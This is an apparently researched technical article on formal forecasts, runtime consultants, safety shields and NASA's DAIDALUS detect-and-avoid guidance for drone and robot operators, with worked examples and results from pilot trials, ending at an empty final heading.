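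Sampling error also affects the displayed time more than it affects the probability. Near 0.99, the probability rises very slowly with time, so a small error in the probability produces a large error in the time. If the computer simulates the 20-second Erlang step 1,000 times and reports the time by which 99% of the runs have finished, the result will usually be between 46 and 54 seconds. With 100 runs, the range widens to 38 to 60 seconds. The displayed time can therefore jump by several seconds between updates even when nothing has happened in the mission. Abioye and colleagues do not state how many runs they used for each forecast, and they assume that sampling error did not affect participants much.

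### What-if forecasts

The same model can forecast the effect of a decision before the operator makes it. At each update, the program also computes completion times for the current swarm with one drone added and with one removed. The "add" and "remove" buttons show these times.

The costs on the buttons do not require a model. Upkeep for n drones costs 0.1n² + 1.3 pounds per second, so adding a seventh drone raises the cost from £4.90 to £6.20 per second.

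Gu and colleagues tried a wider range of what-if questions, but not with operators. One graph shows the probability of success over time for a swarm of five drones and for the same swarm with one drone more or fewer, each with and without recharging. Another shows how the probability of success and the number of recharges change as faster drones replace ordinary ones.

All these forecasts assume that the operator makes at most one more change to the fleet. The main completion time assumes no further changes, and the times on the buttons assume a single change made now. A mission that is forecast to finish late may therefore still succeed easily if the operator responds. The times on the buttons also cannot show the value of waiting, such as adding a drone in a minute if the mission is still behind.

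The number of seconds on a button is the difference between two estimates, each with its own sampling error. If both can be wrong by four seconds, a drone that would save five seconds could appear to save nothing, or even to slow the mission down. Abioye and colleagues suggest that a future version could let operators wait for an exact result. This would require a far more efficient model, because an exact result for four drones and five parcels takes three days to compute. Running more simulations would be more practical, although the forecasts already needed so much computing power that the researchers hosted the study on a server with 16 virtual processors.

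### What the forecast guarantees

The forecast is "formal" because PRISM derives it from an explicit model and a precise question. An exact check gives the true probability for that model with those rates, while sampling estimates it with a known margin of error. Neither method guarantees that the real drones behave like the model.

In the user study, the model probably matched the missions about as closely as it could, because the researchers took the rates for movement, battery drain and recharging from HARIS, the simulator that then ran the missions. Gu and colleagues compared sampled results with exact results from the same model, which tests the sampling but not the model. To test the model, researchers could run many missions without changing the fleet and count how often the drones finished by the displayed time. Neither paper reports such a test.

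The rates could easily be wrong outside the simulator. Suppose a headwind makes each of the ten steps in the table take 24 seconds on average instead of 20. The display still shows a bound of 281 seconds, but the chance of exceeding it is now about 14% instead of 1%. A wrong rate shifts every step in the same direction, so the errors add up instead of tending to cancel out over many steps as random delays do. Running more simulations with the same rates would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

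The revised model leaves out drone failures. Abioye and colleagues acknowledge that real drones crash or lose contact, and suggest that a model with failures could help an operator decide whether to keep a spare. The display would also have to change, because if there is a 2% chance that the swarm loses too many drones to finish, the probability of success never reaches 0.99 and there is no completion time to show.

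### Learning the rates during the mission

Gu and colleagues propose updating the model's parameters as the real system runs. Zhao and colleagues worked out how to do this for a CTMC. Engineers start with a prior estimate λ₀ of a rate and decide how much to trust it, expressed as an equivalent observation time t₀. If the event then happens n times in t seconds, the new estimate is:

λ = (t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t)

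For the headwind, λ₀ might be 0.05 crossings per second, weighted as if it came from observing 20 crossings in 400 seconds. Seven drones flying together collect 600 seconds of flight data in less than a minute and a half. If they complete 24 crossings in that time, the updated rate is (20 + 24) / 1,000, or 0.044 per second. The model's average crossing time rises from 20 seconds to about 23, and will approach the observed 25 as more data arrive.

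The result depends on t₀, which is hard to choose, so Zhao and colleagues let engineers give a range. If t₀ could be anything from 100 to 400 seconds, the crossing time lies between about 23 and 24 seconds. PRISM-PSY, an extension of PRISM, then computes a range for the probability of success. *Sampling-Based Verification of CTMCs with Uncertain Rates* (Badings, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes another method, which draws many sets of rates from a prior distribution, computes the probability for each set, and derives a region that is very likely to contain the result for any further set. Either method would let the display show a range of completion times instead of a single one.

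When a catastrophic failure has never happened, the estimate of its rate depends almost entirely on the prior. For such events, Zhao and colleagues require only partial knowledge, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain value. They prove upper and lower limits on the estimate that hold for every prior consistent with this knowledge.

The approach was tested on a simulated underwater robot that inspects and cleans the mooring chains of floating wind turbines. Before each cleaning attempt, the robot checked which plans for the remaining chains kept the risk of catastrophic damage below 5% and used no more energy than it had left. At the third chain, all eight plans met both limits before the first attempt. Seven met them after one failed attempt, and five after a second. The third attempt succeeded. The results went to the robot's controller, not to an operator.

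More recent work applies similar methods to robots that work with people. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) describes a robot that helps a person get dressed. During the task, the computer uses observations to update the probabilities in a Markov model. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) includes a fleet of mobile robots with a human supervisor, in which any robot may get stuck on the way to its goal.

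All these methods need sensible prior estimates of the model's parameters. Experts often know how long missions take and how many succeed, but few could state the transition rate between two states of a model. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (Gerasimou and Zhao, 2026) describes how to estimate such parameters from what experts do know. In its example, a fruit-picking robot has succeeded in 80% of 200 missions and taken 4.75 seconds on average. A program searches for transition probabilities that reproduce both figures, then uses them to predict the robot's energy use, which nobody has measured. The logs of past parcel missions could supply prior estimates in the same way.

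Updating corrects only the rates that the model already contains. It would help with a steady headwind, but not with a region that suddenly closes to drones, if the model has no state for this. It also reacts slowly to change, because the formula gives old observations the same weight as new ones. If the wind rises late in the mission, earlier observations of calm will keep the estimate too optimistic.

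### Drones out of contact

The forecast also requires the current position of every drone. Abioye and colleagues assumed perfect communication, but noted that connections are a particular problem for drones in cities. If a drone has sent no data for 30 seconds, the program could start the model from the drone's last known position, but the drone may have crashed since then.

A better model would treat the drone's state as uncertain. Suppose that 1% of drones crash on a certain stretch, that a crashed drone is always silent, and that 10% of working drones are out of radio range there. Out of 1,000 drones, about 10 will be silent because they have crashed and 99 because they are out of range. The chance that a silent drone has crashed is therefore 10 in 109, or about 9%. The computer could run the forecast for both cases and weight each result by its probability.

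If the crash rate is known only to be between 1% and 3%, the chance that a silent drone has crashed is between 9% and 24%. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) built monitors that always report the highest risk in such a range. They proved that if the true probabilities lie within the model's intervals, the monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor that has the same observations and knows the exact probabilities. They also showed that the calculation stays manageable as the sequence of observations grows. In their experiments, the monitors were safer and more accurate than ones trained on the same amount of data without a model.

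Abioye and colleagues suggest partially observable Markov decision processes, which combine uncertain states with choices, such as whether to add a drone. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Safety and Performance Guarantees* (Parker, 2019) describes how such a model keeps a running estimate of the true state. But these models would make fast forecasts harder to compute. According to PRISM's manual, statistical model checking is poorly suited to models with choices, because a choice has no probability from which to draw a random run. If PRISM samples such a model anyway, it makes each choice at random, unlike an operator.

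## Recommending the operator's next action

The what-if forecasts in the parcel mission show the effect of adding or removing one drone, but the operator still has to decide which is better. A runtime consultant recommends what to do next. *Runtime Consultants* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) defines it as a program that runs beside a system, as a monitor does, and after every event lists the next actions from which the best outcome is still reachable. The operator can ignore the list, and the consultant then computes a new one from the system's new state, much as a car's navigation system finds another route after a missed turn.

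### Scoring an unfinished run

A consultant needs a value function μ, which is a rule that gives every complete run a score. The score can be a number, such as fuel saved, or simply "satisfies the specification" or "violates it". In the middle of a mission there is only a finite history u, so Fisman and Sudit give u the score of the best run that could still grow out of it:

V(u) = sup { μ(uw) : w is any infinite continuation }

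Here uw is the history followed by the continuation w. The supremum, sup, is the highest score, or the limit that the scores approach if none is highest. The preferred next actions are those that begin a continuation with this score:

A(u) = { a : μ(uaw) = V(u) for some continuation w }

When preferred actions exist, a strong consultant returns all of them and a weak consultant returns at least one. V(u) cannot increase during a run because each event only removes continuations.

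### A worked example

Suppose a rover has to deliver a rock sample. Delivery to the lab earns 100 points and delivery to a storage hut earns 60. Every move costs 10, and a run without a delivery ranks below all others. The mission ends at the lab or the hut, and the rover can make these moves:

- from the start to the ridge, the bridge or the valley
- from the ridge or the bridge to the lab, or back to the start
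- from the valley back to the start, or into a one-way tunnel
- from the tunnel to the hut

At first, the best score is 100 − 20 = 80, over either the ridge or the bridge. The table shows what happens if the operator ignores the advice twice.

| Moves so far | Best score still reachable | Recommended next move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | Ridge or bridge |
| Valley | 60 | Back to the start |
| Valley, tunnel | 30 | Hut |

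From the valley, the rover can still reach the lab on its fourth move and earn 60 points. The tunnel would lead to the hut on the third move and earn only 30, so the consultant recommends turning back. Once the rover is in the tunnel, it can no longer reach the lab, and the consultant recommends the hut instead.

### Several equally good actions

Now suppose the only goal is for the sample to reach the lab eventually. From the start, all three moves are equally good, because the rover can always come back from the valley. From the ridge, going back to the start is as good as going on to the lab. An operator who follows the advice at every step could therefore send the rover back and forth between the start and the ridge forever and never deliver the sample.

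Fisman and Sudit use this kind of loop to prove that some goals have no strong consultant. Strictly, their definition of "strong" requires only the complete list of preferred actions, which always exists, but their proof also requires that anyone who keeps following the list achieves the best score. The loop violates that requirement.

Their remedy is a weak consultant that recommends only moves that bring the rover closer to the lab. When the rover is at the start, it lists the ridge and the bridge. This stops the loop but makes the list harder to interpret. The valley is missing from the first list because it wastes time, while the tunnel is missing from the next because it makes delivery to the lab impossible. An operator who sees only the lists cannot tell which of these reasons applies.

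A strong list would at least make that distinction. If the score is only "satisfied" or "violated" and success is still possible, any action missing from the complete list makes failure certain. The consultant can then also serve as a monitor, with the advantage that the operator sees which actions to avoid before choosing one. Once failure is certain, however, every action scores the same, so the consultant recommends them all and cannot help limit the damage. The points for the hut solve this problem in the first version of the example.

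Loops can also arise when two people or programs share control. *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (2026) gives an example with two policies, each of which would reach its target alone. If control switches between them at the wrong moments, the path cycles forever and reaches neither target.

### Preparing a consultant

Most of the computation happens before the mission. The program starts from a graph of the possible states, finds the targets or the loops with the best scores, and works backwards to find which actions lead to them. It stores a list of recommended actions for each state. For the rover, the list for the valley contains only the move to the start. The number of moves already made doesn't affect the recommendation, because it is the same whichever way the rover goes next.

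During the mission, the consultant only updates the current state and looks up that state's list, which takes the same time however large the graph is. If the score depends on the highest or lowest reward so far, the consultant must also store that reward, so the time grows logarithmically with the largest reward in the graph. The table gives Fisman and Sudit's main results.

| Basis of the score | Is a strong consultant always possible? | Preparation time | Time per answer |
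|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward in the run | No | Polynomial, for a weak one | Logarithmic |
| Lowest reward in the run | Yes | Polynomial | Logarithmic |
| Highest reward that keeps recurring | No | Polynomial, for a weak one | Constant |
| Lowest reward that keeps recurring | No | Polynomial, for a weak one | Constant |
| Long-run average reward | No | Polynomial, for a weak one | Constant |
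| Whether the run satisfies a temporal specification | No | Polynomial, for a weak one | Constant |
| How robustly it satisfies the specification | Yes | Exponential | Constant |

A strong consultant is possible when the score is the lowest reward received, because delay doesn't lower it. For example, if a drone's score is its smallest distance from any obstacle, an operator can circle in open space forever without losing points.

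The robustness score in the last row ranks runs that all satisfy the same specification. For example, if a drone must keep returning to a gate, a run with more frequent visits scores higher. Delay lowers the score, so a strong consultant is possible. However, computing its lists is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every graph.

Fisman and Sudit define a second kind of recommendation for tasks that repeat, such as patrols. It considers only continuations that return to the current state and then repeat. The resulting advice is the best for the current area, but it never involves leaving that area for good, even if there is a better loop elsewhere. For the long-run average, computing all such recommendations is also coNP-complete.

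Preparation time that is polynomial in the size of the graph can still be long when state explosion makes the graph huge, as in the parcel mission. A consultant can use a smaller graph that covers only the specification, but its recommendations may then rely on continuations that the real drones could never carry out.

### Advice and enforcement

A consultant never alters an action. The operator chooses, as a pilot does with guidance bands, which mark the headings or altitudes that lead too close to other traffic. Other tools enforce the specification themselves:

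- An enforcement monitor suppresses, inserts or changes a program's actions, or stops the program.
- A shield replaces a wrong command immediately and otherwise interferes as little as possible.
- Runtime assurance switches to a simpler, trusted controller when the main one threatens to break a safety rule.

A consultant can become an enforcement monitor if engineers add a rule that replaces every action outside the list with one on it.

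The advantage of enforcement over advice is that it doesn't depend on the operator's attention. Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, point out that an operator may neglect a safety rule because of high workload, fatigue or a poor understanding of how the automation will carry out a command. Their shield checks each waypoint before it reaches a drone's autopilot. One rule requires the drone to leave a restricted zone within two time steps. If the operator tells the drone to watch a place in the zone and stay there, the shield sends it out in time, whether or not the operator is looking at the screen.

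However, the same example shows how enforcement can mislead the people and programs giving the orders. The route planner assumes the drone is still in the zone. Its next waypoint may be impossible to reach directly from the drone's real position, so the shield has to change that waypoint too. This mismatch between real and assumed positions can last indefinitely. Humphrey and colleagues designed their shield to end it as soon as later commands allow, for instance when the operator tells the drone to wait.

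When a shield overrides the operator's command, the drone may carry out an order that no person gave. With advice, this mismatch doesn't arise, because the drone receives the command the operator gave. The operator can also use knowledge that the computer lacks, and remains responsible for the choice.

People can accept enforcement. Sumner, DeCastro and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, tested a filter that makes small, smooth corrections to a driver's actions in a racing simulator. It improved safety and satisfaction compared with no assistance, without reducing the drivers' agency or comfort, and it did better than a conventional filter on agency, comfort and satisfaction. Unlike racing drivers, though, drone supervisors often have time to read a recommendation.

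### When the world does not cooperate

V(u) is the best score over everything that could happen next, including events outside the operator's control. Suppose there is also a ford between the start and the lab. The rover crosses it in one move and scores 90 if the water is low, but is lost if the water is high. The consultant now recommends only the ford, because 90 is more than 80, even if the water is low on just one day in a hundred.

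Shields are built on the opposite assumption. Humphrey and colleagues treat a command as wrong if the environment could then force a violation, so a shield with the rule "never lose the rover" would forbid the ford even if high water were extremely rare. A middle option is to use the probability of low water, which somebody has to estimate. If losing the rover scores zero, the ford has the higher average score when that probability is above 80/90, or about 89%.

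The consultant adjusts after an operator departs from its advice, but it chooses each recommendation as if the operator will follow its advice from then on. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a person who follows a recommendation with some probability and otherwise does what they usually do. They show that even rare departures can make the results arbitrarily worse than either the algorithm or the person would achieve alone.

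Suppose a shortcut worth 90 points has five junctions, and a wrong turn at any of them loses the sample. An operator who follows each recommendation with 90% probability gets through only 59% of the time and averages about 53 points. A safer route worth 80 points, where mistakes lose few points, would be better advice for this operator. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's method accounts for such departures when computing recommendations, but it requires estimates of θ and of the person's usual behaviour.

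### What the score leaves out

The operator in the worked example may have sent the rover into the valley to look for a missing colleague. The consultant would still recommend turning back, because it adjusts to the operator's actions without any information about the reasons for them. The proofs guarantee the best result only as measured by the given score.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a case from Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommended box sizes without considering that some items fold or compress. Workers could therefore fit some orders into smaller boxes than it recommended. They also sometimes chose larger boxes, perhaps to save effort, which the algorithm did not consider either. Choosing a smaller box improved on the algorithm's advice, but choosing a larger one may have helped only the worker.

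Enforcement also depends on a complete specification. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint. Three systems that checked only driving safety detected none of the commands that would ruin the mission. With these systems, the car completed between 40% and 48% of its missions, compared with 44% without any protection. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission raised the figure to 73%. An incomplete specification is more dangerous under enforcement, because an operator who notices the omission may be unable to override the system.

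### Evidence from people

Fisman and Sudit's paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. The programme of the Runtime Verification 2026 conference includes a short paper, *Quantitative Refinement of Objectives: Runtime Consultants and Path Planning*. No trial of a runtime consultant with operators appears to have been published.

The closest experiments restrict people's choices instead of advising them, and do not use formal verification. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis et al., 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they chose one burning patch of forest to extinguish at each step. An AI agent scored the patches, and players could choose only those whose scores were close enough to the best. With the most effective cut-off, they did about 30% better than people playing alone and 2% better than the agent. This suggests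 that a list that includes nearly best actions, which a strong consultant would leave out, can be more useful than the single best action, at least when the scores are imperfect.

In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) asked 274 people to rescue a simulated delivery drone from problems such as strong wind or a low battery. They had seven seconds to choose an action, and the system let them select from one, two, four or all six actions. People with only one option decided faster and more accurately. The higher accuracy was a result of the experiment's design, though, because that option was always correct in the nine scored rounds. Cutting the list to two or four actions produced no significant improvement over six.

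People with one option also felt less autonomous than everyone else, and found the work less meaningful than those with two or six. Both differences grew over the ten rounds. A consultant that only highlighted the same action would leave the other actions available, but Faas and colleagues did not test this.

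## Conflict guidance for remote pilots

Pilots of crewed aircraft must watch for other traffic and stay "well clear" of it. A remote pilot cannot look out of the aircraft, so a drone that flies among crewed aircraft needs a detect-and-avoid system. The system's sensors track nearby aircraft, its software predicts conflicts, and its display helps the pilot choose a manoeuvre.

NASA's DAIDALUS is detect-and-avoid software for unmanned aircraft. Its algorithms compute the guidance the pilot sees during flight, and NASA has verified them with a proof assistant. According to the project's web page, *Detect and AvoID Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems (DAIDALUS)*, the software is included in DO-365, a standard for detect-and-avoid systems from the American organisation RTCA. DAIDALUS mostly marks the actions to avoid and lets the pilot choose among the rest, whereas a runtime consultant lists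 the best next actions.

### The definition of well clear

A pilot in a cockpit can judge by eye whether another aircraft is too close, but a program needs numbers. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues (2015), in *DAIDALUS*, give the definition that the software uses by default. Two aircraft lose well clear when their altitudes differ by 450 feet or less and at least one of these conditions holds:

- The horizontal distance between them is 4,000 feet or less.
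- On their present courses they will pass within 4,000 feet of each other, and a measure of the time left, called modified tau, is 35 seconds or less.

For two aircraft that are getting closer, modified tau is:

τ = (r² − D²) / (r × c)

Here r is the horizontal distance, D is 4,000 feet, and c is the closing speed, the rate at which r shrinks. At long range, τ is almost r / c, the time until r would reach zero at that rate. The value of τ falls to zero when the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally.

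The time condition makes the protected zone larger when aircraft approach each other quickly. If one drone is directly behind another, they lose well clear at about 4,600 feet apart when the closing speed is 20 knots, and at about 11,400 feet when it is 170 knots.

The standard is less strict about aircraft without a working transponder, which the drone has to find with its own radar. For these, *Detect-and-Avoid Maneuver Planning* by Wang, Wu and Monk gives a horizontal threshold of 2,200 feet and a time threshold of zero.

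### Detection, bands and alerts

Suppose a drone is flying east at 120 knots. A second drone is approaching from its right, flying north at the same speed and altitude, and the two will collide in 120 seconds. They are 34,400 feet apart and closing at 170 knots, or 286 feet per second.

The detection algorithm extends both flight paths in straight lines and calculates when the drones will lose well clear. Setting τ to 35 gives a quadratic equation for the time, so the algorithm doesn't have to check each future second. Here, the drones will lose well clear 80 seconds from now, when they will be 11,400 feet apart and 40 seconds from colliding.

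The bands algorithm finds which manoeuvres would lead to a loss of well clear. To check directions, it simulates turning the drone one degree at a time, by default at 3 degrees per second. After each step, it extends the new course in a straight line and checks for a loss of well clear within the lookahead time. If it finds one, it adds that direction to a band on the pilot's display. If the drone would lose well clear while still turning, the algorithm also marks every direction further round on that side, because the drone would have to turn through the conflict to reach them. It computes bands for ground speed and vertical speed in a similar way. When there are several other aircraft, it combines their bands.

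When the bands cover every possible manoeuvre, DAIDALUS looks for the earliest time at which the drone could be well clear again without breaching a smaller minimum distance on the way. The display shows the manoeuvres that achieve this as recovery bands.

The alerting algorithm expresses the danger as a level. NASA's *Daidalus*, the software's documentation, lists three default levels: preventive, corrective and warning. According to Wang and colleagues, a preventive alert advises the pilot to keep to the present altitude plan, a corrective alert means the pilot should agree a manoeuvre with air traffic control before making it, and a warning requires the pilot to act immediately.

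Each alert level has its own distance thresholds and alerting time, and the algorithm issues the most severe alert whose conditions are met. The distances are often larger than those that define well clear, so that alerts come early. Monk and Roberts, in *Maintain and Regain Well Clear*, report a pilot trial in which corrective alerts began 55 seconds before the predicted loss of well clear and warnings began 25 seconds before.

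The table applies these times to the example, leaving out the extra distance. Because the two drones have the same speed, a turn of θ degrees at distance r makes them pass r × sin(θ/2) apart. The last column shows the turn that would make them pass 4,000 feet apart if the drone could turn instantly.

| Time until loss of well clear | Distance apart | Turn needed, left or right |
|---|---|---|
| 80 s | 34,300 ft | 13° |
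| 55 s (corrective alert) | 27,200 ft | 17° |
| 38 s | 22,300 ft | 21° |
| 25 s (warning) | 18,600 ft | 25° |
| 8 s | 13,700 ft | 34° |

A pilot who takes 17 seconds to respond to the corrective alert has 38 seconds left. A turn of about 22 degrees in either direction, at 3 degrees per second, is then enough. A left turn takes the drone in front of the other one, and a right turn takes it behind.

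A pilot who receives no alert until the warning and takes 17 seconds to respond has only 8 seconds left. A right turn no longer works, because it increases the closing speed and the drones lose well clear about five seconds into the turn. A left turn of about 40 degrees still works, because it reduces the closing speed. The bands would show this difference by covering every direction to the right.

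### What NASA proved

Muñoz and colleagues described the algorithms in the language of PVS, a proof assistant, and proved them correct. For example, they proved that a direction is in a band exactly when turning to it would cause a loss of well clear before the lookahead time ends. The direction bands therefore include every dangerous direction and no harmless ones.

The theorem assumes that the drone turns at a constant rate and then flies straight, and that every other aircraft keeps its speed and direction throughout the prediction. The 2015 version also assumes that the reported positions and velocities are correct.

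Even a small turn by the other aircraft can change how close the two pass. In the example, a drone that turns 22 degrees to the right with 38 seconds left will pass just over 4,000 feet from the other drone. If the other drone turns 5 degrees to its left at that point, the distance falls to about 3,200 feet. DAIDALUS computes new bands when it receives new data, so the pilot can see the change and turn further, but the earlier bands did not show that this might be necessary.

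The proofs are about the PVS version of the algorithms, but a drone's control station runs software written in Java or C++. Rashid's robot monitor avoids this gap by running the proved code itself. Muñoz and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by running both versions on 95 difficult encounters, at about 180 moments in each. They compared the bands at 400 random points and counted two bands as different if more than 1% of the points disagreed. The bands differed at fewer than 0.1% of the moments. This is strong evidence that the programmers translated the algorithms correctly, though it doesn't prove that they did.

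### Allowing for sensor errors

An error in measured speed can do more harm than an error in measured position, because its effect on the predicted position grows with time. If the other aircraft's measured speed is off by 10 feet per second, its predicted position is off by 800 feet after 80 seconds.

In *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle describe two ways to allow for such errors. The first sets a maximum error for each position and velocity, based on the standard deviations the sensors report. Suppose the standard deviation of horizontal position is 50 feet for the drone and 150 feet for the other aircraft. If engineers allow for two standard deviations, the maximum errors are 100 and 300 feet, and the algorithm allows for an error of 400 feet in the two aircraft's relative horizontal position.

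Narkawicz and colleagues proved that if the real errors stay within the assumed limits and both aircraft fly straight, the algorithm reports every real violation. It may also report violations that would not happen, so the bands can include some harmless directions. Larger limits make the assumption more likely to hold but widen the bands. The algorithm can allow for a smaller speed error at long range and increase it as the aircraft come closer, which keeps distant aircraft from producing very wide bands.

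The second method predicts a violation only when its probability may exceed a chosen threshold. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution of errors. For a probability p, the number of standard deviations to allow for is:

√(1/p − 1)

For p = 5%, this is about 4.4 standard deviations, whereas 1.6 would be enough if the errors were normally distributed. The method is therefore cautious, but it does not assume a particular distribution.

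Narkawicz and colleagues translated the new algorithms into code by hand. When they published these additions, they had not yet compared the code with the PVS version or chosen suitable settings.

### NASA's comparison of four displays

None of these proofs shows that pilots fly more safely with bands on the screen. Mueller, Santiago and Watza (2016), in *Piloted "Well Clear" Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance*, tested this with 16 active-duty military drone pilots, who averaged 1,100 hours of drone experience. Each pilot flew four simulated missions, each with a different display, and met six to eight aircraft per mission. Real air traffic controllers took part and were told to approve every manoeuvre request, so the pilots faced realistic delays but no refusals.

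All four displays showed the position and relative altitude of other aircraft and gave the same alerts, but they differed in how they helped the pilot choose a manoeuvre. The last column of the table shows the share of predicted losses of well clear that happened and for which the researchers held the pilot responsible.

| Display | Help with choosing a manoeuvre | Losses of well clear |
|---|---|---|
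| Information only | None | Just under 20% |
| Vector planner | The pilot points an arrow in a direction, or looks at blocks of altitude, and the colour shows the expected alert | About 10% |
| Stratway+ | Yellow bands for headings and altitudes to avoid, green bands for recovery | 6% |
| Omni Bands | Bands whose colour and pattern show the alert level | 4% |

Pilots had significantly fewer losses with either band display than with the information-only display (p = 0.016 for Stratway+ and p = 0.001 for Omni Bands). The vector planner offered much the same information as the bands, but pilots had to rotate an arrow to check each heading. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the band displays had significantly fewer losses than the alternatives, but the differences from the vector planner do not reach the usual 5% level (p = 0.56 for Stratway+ and p = 0.09 for Omni Bands). The trial is therefore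 stronger evidence for giving pilots guidance than for showing it as permanent bands rather than an arrow.

Across all displays, only 30% of losses brought the aircraft within both 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically. The others broke only the time condition, and none became a near mid-air collision.

Longer warnings helped pilots stay well clear, but extra time beyond 20 seconds made little difference. When the first reliable alert came less than 20 seconds before the predicted loss of well clear, 40 of 75 encounters ended in a loss, mostly because the other aircraft had manoeuvred late. With 70 to 80 seconds of warning, pilots whose display gave only information still lost well clear in 9 of 36 encounters, compared with 8 of 96 on the other three displays. Some of them avoided the other aircraft but then turned back to their route too early, a mistake that a longer warning cannot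 prevent.

Half of the pilots flew with perfect sensor data and the other half with simulated errors. The errors made no significant difference to the number or severity of losses. However, each group had only eight pilots, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The errors were also fairly mild. The error in altitude changed by an average of 18 feet between measurements, compared with 36 feet in flight tests. And the researchers did not hold pilots responsible for apparent losses caused purely by altitude errors.

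The altitude errors caused unnecessary manoeuvres. Aircraft often pass each other 500 feet apart vertically, only 50 feet more than the threshold. When the measured altitude of an aircraft without a transponder jumped up and down, alerts appeared and disappeared, and some pilots moved away from traffic that was already well clear.

### Bands and verification

In an earlier draft of their paper, Mueller and colleagues state that JADEM, a different NASA program from DAIDALUS, produced the alerts on all four displays and the guidance for the vector planner and Omni Bands. DAIDALUS therefore did not produce the display with the fewest losses, although the trial can be mistaken for a test of it because NASA developed both. Mueller and colleagues do not describe JADEM as formally verified.

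Stratway+ may have been more closely related to DAIDALUS. Mueller and colleagues refer to a 2015 experiment at NASA's Langley Research Center for this display, and Muñoz and colleagues cite the same experiment as part of their work with DAIDALUS, but neither group says the two programs are the same. Even if they were, the trial would not show what verification contributes, because Stratway+ and Omni Bands did not differ significantly (p = 0.21) and also used different colours.

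The only losses of well clear attributed to pilots with Omni Bands happened while the aircraft were moving apart. The alerting program treated such aircraft as if they would never be close, even when they were still within 4,000 feet, so the pilots received no alert. Under the definition of well clear, any distance below 4,000 feet counts as a loss, whichever way the aircraft are moving. Verification could have helped here, because anyone who tried to prove that the alerts matched the definition would have found the fault.

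Pilots have also flown with DAIDALUS itself. Wang and colleagues mention two sets of trials, one to validate the first version of the standard and one with smaller drones. They combined the results with those from another system to study which way pilots turn. They calculated that turning towards the side the other aircraft is coming from, to pass behind it, usually adds less time and distance. About three quarters of the pilots' turns went that way. The analysis included only conflicts that the pilots had resolved, so it cannot show how often they lost well clear, and there was no unverified version for comparison.

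### Response times

In Monk and Roberts's trial, ten pilots used bands from JADEM, and half of them also saw green bands on safe headings and altitudes. After an alert, the pilots with green bands took 6 seconds on average to begin entering a manoeuvre, while the others took 5. Pilots lost well clear only once with each version in the ordinary encounters, so the extra second did no measurable harm.

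Monk and Roberts also forced some losses by making other aircraft swerve into the drone's path. The display then recommended a recovery manoeuvre, which pilots followed in 359 of 365 cases. They took about 9 seconds to send the final command. Showing a range of headings rather than only an arrow made no significant difference.

Responses take longer when the pilot has to talk to a controller. *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) summarises early trials of ACAS Xu, another detect-and-avoid system. Pilots took 17 seconds on average to respond to the system's bands, including time spent coordinating with air traffic control. Several lost well clear separation, in some cases because they had returned to their route too soon, chosen a poor manoeuvre or spent too long talking to the controller.

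The worked example shows how a delay can spoil correct guidance. When the corrective alert appears, 55 seconds before the loss, a right turn of 18 degrees is just outside the band, which is correct for a turn that starts immediately. If the pilot chooses that turn, asks the controller and sends the command 17 seconds later, the drone will pass the other one at about 3,350 feet and lose well clear. Pilots have some protection because, as Wang and colleagues note, they usually turn a few degrees past the edge of the band. They can also correct the course when the band grows.

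### Simulated pilots who follow every band

ACAS Xu works differently from DAIDALUS. Its developers described encounters as a Markov model with uncertain states, calculated the best responses in advance and stored the results in tables of about 5 gigabytes. They optimised these tables for avoiding collisions, then used them to derive the bands for remaining well clear. The horizontal display has 13 sectors, each 15 degrees wide.

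Stroeve and colleagues simulated 72 encounters between two drones that both used ACAS Xu and would otherwise have collided. The simulated pilots moved to the nearest edge of the bands and returned to their course whenever the bands allowed it. In some runs, an added 10-second delay for coordination with air traffic control brought the total delay for most responses to 14.5 seconds. The table shows how often the drones lost well clear.

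| Bands that the pilots follow | No sensor errors, short delay | No sensor errors, long delay | Sensor errors, short delay | Sensor errors, long delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical | 2.8% | 9.7% | 0.8% | 4.2% |
| Vertical only | 12.5% | 23.6% | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| Horizontal only | 16.7% | 27.8% | 13.8% | 21.4% |

The longer delay increased losses in every row, although the algorithm and the encounters stayed the same. Stroeve and colleagues also attribute some of the losses to ACAS Xu itself, which they found often fails to meet the limits in the standard. Surprisingly, sensor errors reduced the number of losses. The loss rates do not apply to ordinary flying, because every encounter began on a collision course and neither pilot gave way under the rules of the air.

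Some drones stayed well clear but could not get past each other. When both turned away, the bands disappeared, so both turned back, and the bands reappeared. Stroeve and colleagues call this a livelock. In one encounter it happened with the short delay but not with the long one, so a faster response is not always better. In up to 17% of runs, depending on the settings, guidance continued for more than two minutes after the drones should have passed each other.

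The bands show which headings to avoid now, but they contain no information about the drone's planned route, so they do not show how to get back on course without meeting the same aircraft again. DAIDALUS has the same limitation, and its proofs do not address it, because the theorem about bands covers only a single turn followed by straight flight. Stroeve and colleagues expect controllers and sensible pilots to break many livelocks, but an autopilot that followed the bands strictly might not.

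### Bands compared with a recommended route

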